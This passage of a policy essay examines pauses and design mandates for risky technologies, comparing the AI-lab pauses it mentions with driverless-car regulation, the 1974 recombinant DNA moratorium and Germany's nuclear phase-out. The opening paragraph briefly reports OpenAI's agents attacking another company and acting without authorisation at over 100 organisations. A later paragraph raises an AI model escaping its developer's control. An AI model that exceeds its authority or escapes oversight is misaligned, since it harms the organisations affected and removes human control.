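Commercial interests could explain the summer and September pauses more simply. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any business in that position would want to stop and fix the problem, if only to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way because no incident prompted it. The delay could still benefit Anthropic through the reputation with recruits that Amodei relies on, which would give the company a reason to remain cautious.

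A company's motive for pausing matters less for the repairs than for how long it would keep waiting if they took six months instead of six weeks. A patched flaw is equally safe whatever the reason for patching it, but after six months a rival might have overtaken the company. The promise Anthropic revised in February would let it resume in that situation.

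## Driverless cars and the cost of waiting for a safer one

The usual alternative to a driverless car is a car driven by a person, and more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. A rule that delays driverless cars may therefore lead to more deaths. Whether it does depends on how safe the cars already are and how much safer they can become before the public uses them.

### RAND's case for starting early

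In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many lives could be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared three rules, which would let consumers use the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all the conditions they tried in the short term. In the long term it saved more in all of them, often by over half a million.

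These were scenarios, not forecasts. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the user supplies the assumptions: how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how fast driverless cars will spread and improve, how much extra travel they will cause, and whether owners can upgrade the driverless cars they already have. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations of these assumptions, so "all conditions" means all the futures they thought worth including.

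Kalra and Groves also assumed that large safety gains would be slow and difficult before release, and much quicker once many people used the cars. Driverless software improves through exposure to unfamiliar roads, weather and situations, and a small test fleet encounters few of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the futures in detail.

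| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND paid for the report from donations and its own income. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company he had co-founded, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND says neither he nor the companies influenced the report. Its arithmetic is simple enough for a reader to check.

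### A small version of the calculation

The number of lives saved in a year is roughly D × s × r, where D is the number of people who would die that year if humans did all the driving, s is the share of miles that driverless cars cover, and r is how much safer they are than human drivers. Suppose D stays at 37,000 and s rises steadily to 80%, over 40 years for the early start and 30 for the late one, as in RAND's model. Suppose also that the early cars improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer in 15 years. In year 10 of the early start, s is 20% and r is 63%, so the cars save about 4,700 lives. Over 50 years, the early start saves about 777,000 lives and the late start about 400,000. The ratio of these totals is almost the same as in RAND's results. RAND's totals are higher at least partly because it assumed that Americans would drive more each year.

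Only about 53,000 of those 777,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit comes later, because people take decades to switch and the early start lets them begin sooner. Starting early would therefore save more lives even if engineers could make the cars 90% safer by year 15 without any customers. If sales began then, with the quicker 30-year switch, waiting would save about 533,000 lives, 244,000 fewer than the early start.

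A public backlash could reverse the answer. Kalra warned that a crash involving even a fairly safe car "could grind the industry to a halt". Suppose a government bans the cars after a terrible crash in year 5. When the ban ends, the cars are no safer, and the 40-year switch starts over.

| | Lives saved over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Early start, no ban | 777,000 |
| Early start, 10-year ban | 404,000 |
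| Early start, 20-year ban | 204,000 |
| Late start | 400,000 |

A ten-year ban cancels the advantage of starting early. With a 20-year ban, starting early saves only half as many lives as waiting. Assuming a late start carried no risk of a ban, starting early would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a 20-year ban was above about two in three.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save lives if early use improved them quickly, though it also mentioned the danger of a backlash. The 2017 report was more cautious and concluded that a standard somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect" might save the most lives.

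San Francisco residents and others wrote to California's utilities regulator about plans for paid driverless taxis, and their comments give some evidence of what provokes a backlash. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed these comments and found complaints about erratic driving, broken traffic rules and blocked emergency vehicles, though the commenters were not a cross-section of the public. The paper also cites research in which people expected a higher level of safety from an automated car than from a human driver.

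### Waymo's crash record

People mostly hail driverless cars from companies that own the fleets, whereas Kalra and Groves imagined consumers buying them. One such company, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, regularly publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are approximate, and some are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

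| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The human figures come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that people fail to report 32% of them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

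Waymo produced this analysis of its own product, so it has an interest in the result. But peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and the crash counts come from reports that federal rules require. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outside researchers can repeat the calculation. The 95% reduction is the least certain figure, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it has a police report confirming the injury, and the total is so small that three missing reports would double it. Even then, the reduction would be about 90%.

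In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, objects to comparing a new robotaxi with the average human driver. That average includes drunk drivers, inexperienced drivers and 20-year-old cars without modern safety features. Waymo can partly answer this by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven cars and 90% below those for the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. But Waymo has no comparable figures for sober or professional drivers. The lack of figures for professionals matters because a passenger who cannot get a robotaxi will often ride with a professional driver instead.

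The record also bears on RAND's assumption about learning. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues calculated that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was already 85% below the human rate in October 2023, after 7.14 million miles. Since then the distance has grown 38-fold, and the reduction has stayed about the same. The reduction in serious crashes relative to the human rate seems to have grown, from 85% in a study of about 56 million miles (summarised in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) to 92% at around 170 million and 95% now. But the counts are small, each figure includes all the earlier miles, and Waymo has added cities and changed its benchmark, so these totals don't show how much the cars learned from wider use.

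Waymo's injury record was better than RAND's 75% standard while its fleet was still small. For Waymo, a strict standard might have caused less delay than Kalra and Groves feared. But the evidence came from driving without a human at the wheel, so a regulator who demanded it before allowing any driverless miles could never have received it.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or roughly one death for every 80 million miles. At that rate, three or four people would die over Waymo's 271 million miles. A difference of one or two fatal crashes would greatly change the comparison, and the national rate is only a rough guide to city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

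Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that companies would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably a car avoids injuries and deaths. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive that far. A rule that required this proof before release would be a ban in practice, even if it was intended as a performance standard.

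Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes that humans cause, but they provide little evidence about any new kind of fatal crash that the software might cause. Koopman also points out that a software update can introduce a fault that did not show up in the earlier miles.

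Koopman's larger objection is that an average can hide who gets hurt. He imagines driverless cars cutting road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but with every victim a child on a school crossing, and doubts that anyone would accept it. Waymo's figures show no such shift so far, since injuries to pedestrians fell by more than injuries overall. But its crash counts leave out some dangers, such as a patient dying because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance. KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to operators in July 2026 about a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews.

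### California suspends Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and knocked them into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met state officials the next day. It showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The state's motor vehicle department learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

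The California DMV (2023) said it issued the order because the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and because Cruise's silence had made it harder for officials to judge the danger. The second reason matters for any policy of learning by use, because regulators who allow an imperfect technology onto the streets can improve the rules only if companies tell them about faults. If Cruise had kept its permits, other companies might have concluded that they could hide a crash without penalty.

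The suspension had no fixed length, but the department required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, so in principle it was a pause with a safety condition. Cruise later stopped operating, and General Motors scaled back its robotaxi plans, according to Fox News' *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan*. A pause can become permanent without a regulator deciding so if the company or its owner concludes that meeting the condition isn't worth the money.

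The order applied only to Cruise. KQED reported that the state had authorised two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to run driverless taxis in San Francisco that August. Waymo kept operating after the order, and its rides grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. Waymo was expanding in several cities, so this growth does not measure how many of Cruise's passengers it gained.

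Some of those passengers probably went back to human drivers at first, because Waymo was still small. Whether that made them less safe depends on Cruise's crash rate, which can't be inferred from Waymo's good record. The suspension also removed a competitor that might have pushed Waymo to improve or cut its prices, and a second design that engineers could have learned from. Still, the order looks more like a switch to a safer operator than a delay in getting safer cars, because Waymo had a strong record and was already allowed to drive on the same streets.

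Suspending all driverless cars, rather than one company's, would have done more harm. Waymo has covered at least 75 million miles in the Bay Area since October 2023, with about six fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark for San Francisco. Waymo's figures imply about 450 more injury crashes if people had driven those miles instead. Kalra had warned about this kind of backlash against driverless cars, and California limited it by punishing one company for its own conduct.

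### New York's rule about a human driver

New York State still requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply for permits to run driverless taxis outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

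Drivers' unions led the opposition. WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports that the Independent Drivers Guild collected more than 20,000 signatures for a ban on testing and services. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance feared that robotaxis would destroy its members' trade. Open Plans, which campaigns for public transport, argued that Waymo's cars did not suit the city's streets. Opponents elsewhere also point to robotaxis that have blocked fire engines and ambulances in situations where a human driver could at least have moved the car.

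In reply, Waymo and its supporters cite the crash figures and the needs of people who cannot drive. Massachusetts does not allow self-driving cars either, and at a hearing in Cambridge, the city's disability coordinator called them "a key to independence". Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) reports that she also said human drivers sometimes discriminate against disabled passengers.

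New York's law is a design mandate, so it bans a driverless car that causes 95% fewer serious crashes than people do just as it bans one that causes more. An equivalency clause would let a company remove the driver once it had shown that its cars were at least as safe, and legislators could add a separate requirement about emergency crews. But Waymo's current evidence might not satisfy such a clause in snowy parts of the state such as Buffalo, because none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow.

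New York City had allowed Waymo to test eight cars until the end of March 2026, with a specialist at the wheel. Such tests can reveal many faults, including problems with snow, at little risk to the public. They cannot fully show what a car does when nobody is there to take over, as in the seconds after Cruise's car first stopped. New York can wait for evidence from driverless cars in Phoenix or San Francisco and keep human drivers in the meantime, but there would be no such evidence if every city waited.

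The law was still in place in September 2026, when a new group backed by Waymo began campaigning to change it. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that the group argues for the change on traffic safety grounds and has recruited several well-known political figures.

Minneapolis came close to adopting a similar rule that autumn. On 1 October its council voted 7–6 to require every robotaxi to have a licensed "human monitor", paid at least the minimum wage, in the driver's seat from October 2027. Waymo called this "a de facto ban", since a company that must pay someone to sit in the car saves little by automating the driving. FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026) reports that Mayor Jacob Frey agreed and vetoed the measure the next day. He said the city should regulate the cars for safety but allow them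 to operate.

On 15 October seven Minneapolis council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine they needed. FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* reports that Robin Wonsley, who had championed the measure, planned to propose a resolution focused on drivers' jobs if the override failed. Better crash figures would not resolve that objection, because the cars are likely to replace more driving jobs as they become safer.

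## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the required safe strain

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain genetic experiments before those experiments had hurt anyone. Some of the detailed rules that followed the pause required researchers to use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory.

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, explained in its 1976 guidelines that the technique could move genes from virtually any organism into the cells of a completely unrelated one. Researchers had already put genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the gut. The bacterium copies the new gene as it multiplies, and may also make the protein the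 gene codes for. Researchers hoped to use the technique to study genes and to produce drugs such as insulin. Cobb recalls in *Money and murder* (2025) that they were also terrified of creating new diseases by accident.

### The letter and the meeting at Asilomar

Concern about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, suggested to his student Janet Mertz in 1970. She would join a monkey virus to a virus that infects bacteria and put the result into bacteria. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Mertz described the plan while taking a course the next year. Robert Pollack, one of her instructors, phoned Berg to talk him out of it, because the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment. The concern returned in 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California,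 San Francisco (UCSF) began splicing genes in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and Berg became its chairman.

In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked for a pause on only the experiments it thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues set no end date. They asked researchers to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and had at least partly settled the open questions, and they called for an international meeting to discuss them. Boyer and Cohen, two of the people best placed to profit from the technique, both signed. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies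 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. Nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments, a difficulty that Gans later modelled. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, asking how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". The participants agreed that researchers could resume work if they matched their containment to the estimated danger, using physical barriers such as controlled air flow and biological ones such as weakened bacteria.

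On 27 February, the day the meeting ended, a new NIH committee adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. For laboratories that could meet those rules, the pause had lasted seven months. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) instead describes a two-year moratorium that ended with NIH's full guidelines of 23 June 1976. That overstates the pause for the field as a whole, but some groups waited even longer for the tools they wanted. In January 1977, UCSF researchers who planned to work with mammalian genes were still waiting for NIH to certify a more advanced tool.

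The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 required little beyond normal laboratory practice, while P4, the level for dangerous or human genetic material, required the equivalent of a military laboratory for biological weapons. The guidelines also graded biological barriers and specified which bacteria and which vectors, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, each experiment had to use. NIH's director had to certify a new vector before anyone could use it. These rules were a design mandate, like the American headlamp rules, so a researcher who had built something safer could not use it until officials approved it.

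### A strain built to die

No suitably weak bacterium existed at the time of the Asilomar meeting. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed one there and volunteered to make it. He planned to weaken K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories already used, so that it would die quickly if it escaped. He called the result chi-1776.

The strain cannot make diaminopimelic acid, which it needs for its cell wall, or thymine, which it needs for its DNA, so it grows only where someone supplies them. It is also sensitive to ultraviolet light and to bile, which it would meet in the gut. Curtiss added these weaknesses over several generations of bacteria. CGSC's *Strain χ1849*, a catalogue entry for the strain's great-grandparent, shows that this ancestor already had mutations affecting diaminopimelic acid but could still make thymine. The ancestor also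 lacked two of the later mutations, one of which scientists have linked to bile sensitivity.

The strain needed several weaknesses because a new mutation can undo an old one. According to Curtiss, between one in 10 million and one in a billion chi-1776 cells regained resistance to bile. A flask can hold many billions of cells, so some cells in every large culture would probably regain it. A US patent covering the strain, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, therefore recommends deleting a stretch of DNA or disabling the same function twice. If each of two independent mutations reverses in one cell in 10 million, both reverse in one cell in 100 trillion.

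Tests supported the design. The strain did not survive passage through the gut of germ-free rats, even without competing bacteria. Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss (1980), in *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776*, found that blood serum from both healthy and sick people killed it readily. They had checked because some laboratories using the strain might be close to hospitals. Less reassuringly, another experiment indicated that the strain's sensitivity to bile could vary.

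*Safety by design* dates the strain's introduction to a few years after researchers first cloned an animal gene in 1973. That was quick for a new organism, but the experiments that needed it had to wait.

The fragility that made chi-1776 safe also made it awkward to use. It needs special nutrients, and sudden changes in the concentration of its surroundings can damage it. A German culture collection still grows it at 30°C, well below body temperature, according to DSMZ's *DSM 3804*. Researchers also built a hardier strain, DP50, which lacked some of these defects, but making the bacterium easier to use weakened the containment. *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS* reports that DP50 survived better in the gut. When experimenters gave animals more than 10 million cells, mutants that could again make diaminopimelic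 acid settled there permanently.

Laboratories eventually abandoned chi-1776 for strains that were easier to work with. Like chi-1776, many of today's laboratory strains cannot make a nutrient they need, which makes them less likely to survive if they escape.

### Cambridge, Congress and the relaxation

The NIH guidelines did not satisfy everyone. When Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned new recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where both are based, imposed a moratorium. The council lifted it early in 1977 after a debate that Cook-Deegan calls rancorous. Several other local governments passed similar measures. A city can do little to stop restricted research from moving outside its borders. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a young biologist who later worked on insulin at Harvard, had to continue her research elsewhere.

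Congress seemed likely to act next. Members had introduced two bills by March 1977 and another 14 over the next few years, but none became law. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons. The NIH committee was operating and had added members who were not scientists, researchers lobbied hard, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists had also shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature, which made the laboratory version look less alarming.

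Curtiss, who made the safe strain, came to think that many experiments did not need it. He had agreed to the original pause, but by the time he wrote a letter about the bills in June 1977, he regarded experiments with ordinary K-12 as harmless and wanted NIH to ease its requirements for them (Curtiss, 1977). The University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines* gives reasons for thinking ordinary K-12 harmless, including defects in its outer surface that affect its ability to attach to the gut. NIH eventually eased its requirements, and most work with K-12 is now exempt from the guidelines, according to UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines*.

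### Three ways to make insulin

In the 1970s, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cows. Three American groups tried to make human insulin in bacteria, and each dealt with the rules differently.

| Group | Source of the human insulin gene | Where the group worked with it | Result in summer and autumn 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Copied from natural genetic material | A laboratory in France | Failed, partly because of contamination |
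| Harvard | Copied from natural genetic material | A military research centre in England | Failed because of contamination |
| Genentech and City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles | Built from chemicals | California | Human insulin on 24 August |

UCSF began with the rat gene. Its researchers wanted to use a vector called pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory had designed. The vector was easier to use than the alternatives, and its designers expected it to be less likely to pass from one bacterium to another. In December 1976, Boyer asked NIH to approve it. The NIH committee gave provisional approval in mid-January but wanted more data before the director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, heard about the approval by telephone and began the experiment, apparently without understanding that the vector was not yet certified.

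He learned the difference at a laboratory meeting on 4 February. The work continued, and by 2 March he had confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. After the head of his department spoke to NIH, he destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. Ullrich repeated the experiment with another vector, pMB9, as soon as NIH certified it on 18 April, and his laboratory chiefs announced the result on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* revealed the breach in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) wrongly reported that the bacteria, rather than the vector, lacked certification.

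Cook-Deegan describes the breach as inadvertent at first, which fits the dates only until early February. The drug company Eli Lilly later argued in a patent case that the university's researchers had knowingly used the uncertified vector. Data from May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and Cook-Deegan describes pMB9 as technically inferior and less safe. The rule had therefore made UCSF repeat a successful experiment with a slightly riskier vector. Repeating it delayed the group by less than three months. NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July, about seven months after Boyer's request. It had good reason to wait, because nobody had yet tested the designers' claims.

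In 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard got bacteria to make rat insulin, with Villa-Komaroff doing the cloning. The human gene was harder because natural human DNA required P4 containment, which very few US laboratories had. Gilbert's team went to Porton Down, a British military research centre, for a month. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, reported that a contaminated tube ruined the results. According to Stern, the contamination happened while the team was preparing to travel, and the researchers found it too late to start again within the month. Ullrich went to an Eli Lilly laboratory in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, and his materials became contaminated on the way.

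Genentech, which Boyer had founded with the investor Bob Swanson, used a gene that its partners at City of Hope built from commercially available chemicals, so it didn't need natural human DNA. The NIH guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's researchers needed only minimal precautions and could do their cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

### Whether the rules picked the winner

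NIH's rules may have helped Genentech win the race. They sent both rivals abroad, and without those trips the rivals might have avoided the contamination, or at least had time to recover from it.

But Genentech had other advantages. Stern thinks Ullrich would have made human insulin later than Genentech in any case. He thinks Gilbert's team might have made it at about the same time if the work in England had gone well, but would still have been much further from a saleable product. Genentech's partners had designed a chemical link that let them separate the insulin from the bacterial protein attached to it, and they had already practised on a simpler hormone. Stern attributes much of the company's success to its focus. The universities also had to train students and investigate how genes work, and copying a natural gene taught them more biology than building an artificial one.

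The rules made synthetic DNA more attractive, but they did not cause anyone to invent the method, and Genentech's partners had other reasons to use it. In *Making, Cloning, and the Expression of Human Insulin Genes in Bacteria* (2020), Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, recalls that they wanted to know whether people could design and build new genes that worked in bacteria. The method had also just become much faster. The first artificial gene had taken 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years, but Keiichi Itakura, a chemist at City of Hope, could make his own genes in weeks.

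Synthetic genes had one possible safety advantage, because a builder knows every part of them, while natural material can contain sequences that nobody intended to copy. But critics at the time also feared that insulin-making bacteria would escape, settle in people's bodies and cause an epidemic of diabetic comas, and a synthetic insulin gene could in principle do this as well as a natural one. National Geographic's *Frankenstein Can’t Come Out And Play Today* (2015) notes that no such epidemic occurred, probably because making insulin only drains a bacterium's energy. Genentech's first bacteria were probably safer in this respect, for a reason unrelated to the rules. The company made the two halves of the insulin molecule separately, each attached to a large bacterial protein, and joined them afterwards, so an escaped bacterium would presumably have made no working insulin. NIH had based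 its exemption on where the DNA came from, without considering what the bacteria would produce.

### What the pause and the mandate cost

Cook-Deegan considers the guidelines a remarkable success because they adapted to new knowledge and nearly everyone respected them. On this view, a short pause persuaded the public that scientists took the danger seriously and helped prevent a law that would have been much harder to change. NIH's director used the threat of such a law to make researchers comply. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the UCSF breach could have led to stricter legislation if it had come out in the spring of 1977, while Congress was debating its bills.

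Critics reply that the danger was never real. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who sat on the committee that developed the guidelines, called it "imaginary" at the time. Trevor Klee, in his newsletter, finds it hard to see what everyone was so afraid of. Delay kept patients on pig and cow insulin, which he points out was clearly worse for them than human insulin because it was more likely to cause allergic reactions and its supply was complicated.

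Later evidence supports the critics' view of the size of the hazard. After NIH relaxed the rules, ordinary laboratories worked with K-12 for decades, and the feared epidemics did not follow. This is stronger evidence than an absence of accidents in sealed laboratories, where the precautions might have prevented them. But nobody had this evidence in 1974, and some of the evidence about the hazard came from experiments done under the guidelines. For example, researchers tested the spread of pBR322 in weakened bacteria, which they could not have done under a ban on all such work.

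Patients also probably lost less from the pause than its length suggests. While the riskier experiments were on hold, researchers greatly improved methods for reading and building DNA. Gilbert's new method of reading DNA was about ten times as fast as the old one. Genentech needed the advances in building DNA to make its insulin, so an earlier start on gene splicing might not have brought the drug to market much before 1983, when Eli Lilly first sold it. The pause probably contributed little to these advances, since scientists had been working on both problems before it began.

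The seven-month pause on the most worrying experiments did little harm and gave scientists time to agree on precautions. The later rules about approved strains, vectors and sources of DNA did more harm, because they remained in force while evidence accumulated that many of them were unnecessary. Still, NIH could revise its list without an act of Congress, and testing a new vector took months, whereas rules written around one reactor design can shut out an alternative for decades.

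### Why scientists complied

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do these experiments. Their leaders knew one another, and many of them were worried. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said that the new techniques still had no practical application, so a laboratory that waited risked losing a discovery but not a market. In 1976 Genentech began with $1,000 from its founders and $100,000 from a venture capital firm.

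NIH could withhold public funding, a penalty that scientists feared. It held up Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months after it emerged that a document covering his experiments was missing from the agency's files, although investigators found that he had followed the safety rules. Privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines too, though they were not required to. NIH did little policing, and the office responsible described itself as "desperately understaffed". The UCSF breach stayed out of the news for six months. The system depended mainly on researchers' willingness to follow it and their fear that Congress would impose something worse.

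That willingness weakened as the rewards grew. No known violation occurred during the 1974 pause, but UCSF broke the guidelines in 1977, when several groups were racing for the same gene. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease. He treated them in Israel and Italy while his university was still considering his proposal, which it later rejected. He lied to his collaborators and the patients about using recombinant DNA. Cline had to give up his post as head of department and lost several grants, so the rules were enforced, but only after he had treated the patients.

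Anyone who uses Asilomar as a model for AI has to allow for these conditions. As in 1974, only a few groups can do the work, since few companies can train a frontier model. But these companies depend on investors and customers, so no public agency can discipline them by withholding a grant. A company that waits could lose its place in the market as well as the credit for a discovery. Safety is also harder to test. Researchers could feed chi-1776 to rats and check whether the bacteria survived, but nobody has an equally simple way to show that a more capable AI model would be harmless if it escaped its developer's control.

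## Nuclear power: bans and rules written around one reactor design

NIH also mandated a design when it required a weakened bacterium for gene splicing, but it could relax its rules within a few years. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and may run for 60, so a rule that favours one design can shape the industry for generations. The United States wrote its licensing rules around one kind of reactor, and developers of other kinds struggled to fit their designs to those rules. Germany and Japan instead shut down working reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and coal and gas replaced much of the lost electricity.

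### Germany closes its reactors

Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011. An earlier government had agreed to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had recently postponed the last closures until the 2030s. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, Merkel's government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately and soon restored the 2022 deadline. Those eight never restarted, and Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

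Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on records of electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power station output to predict each station's hourly output. They then ran it for the years up to 2017, once with the closures and once without.

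The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year, about a tenth of Germany's consumption. Hard-coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more than they otherwise would have, and gas plants 8.3 TWh more. Net exports fell by 10.2 TWh, though Germany still exported more electricity than it imported throughout the period.

Coal smoke contains fine particles and gases that shorten lives. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, and they valued each life at $7.9 million. They also tested whether the closures had led Germany to build more wind and solar power.

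| Yearly cost of the closures | Main estimate | If the closures also brought more renewables |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs, including imports | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Total | $12.2 billion | $10.4 billion |

The main total also includes $0.2 billion for illness and subtracts about the same amount for the accident risk and nuclear waste that the closures avoided.

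### How firm the German estimate is

The cost of the deaths is the least certain part. Jarvis and colleagues estimated $4.3 billion, half the main figure, when they used air-quality monitor readings instead of reported emissions, but this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a power station. Using a lower official value for a human life would cut the total to $6.4 billion. The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It used data up to 2019 and still found that coal and imports had replaced most of the nuclear power, as Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*.

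Other work reaches similar conclusions. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates that Germany could have avoided a total of 5,800 deaths by keeping its reactors. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have caused that many in a little over five years. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) calls some of the 2020 study's assumptions open to criticism, but considers the gap between costs and benefits too large for better assumptions to close. It also notes that the study counted deaths only in Germany, although smoke crosses borders.

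A ban on a dangerous technology can still be worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a catastrophe would have to be for Germany's nuclear closures to break even. Over 21 years, a yearly cost of $12 billion adds up to about $250 billion, a third of the highest estimate for the cost of Fukushima. The closures would break even only if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale. Using the published study's lowest estimate of the closures' cost, the chance would still have to be about one in ten.

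The actual chance was probably far smaller. One pessimistic estimate they cite is a 50% chance of another Fukushima somewhere in the world within 60 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as risky as the average, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was about 1%. A German accident might have cost more than Fukushima, but at that probability it would have had to cost about ten times as much to justify even the lowest estimate.

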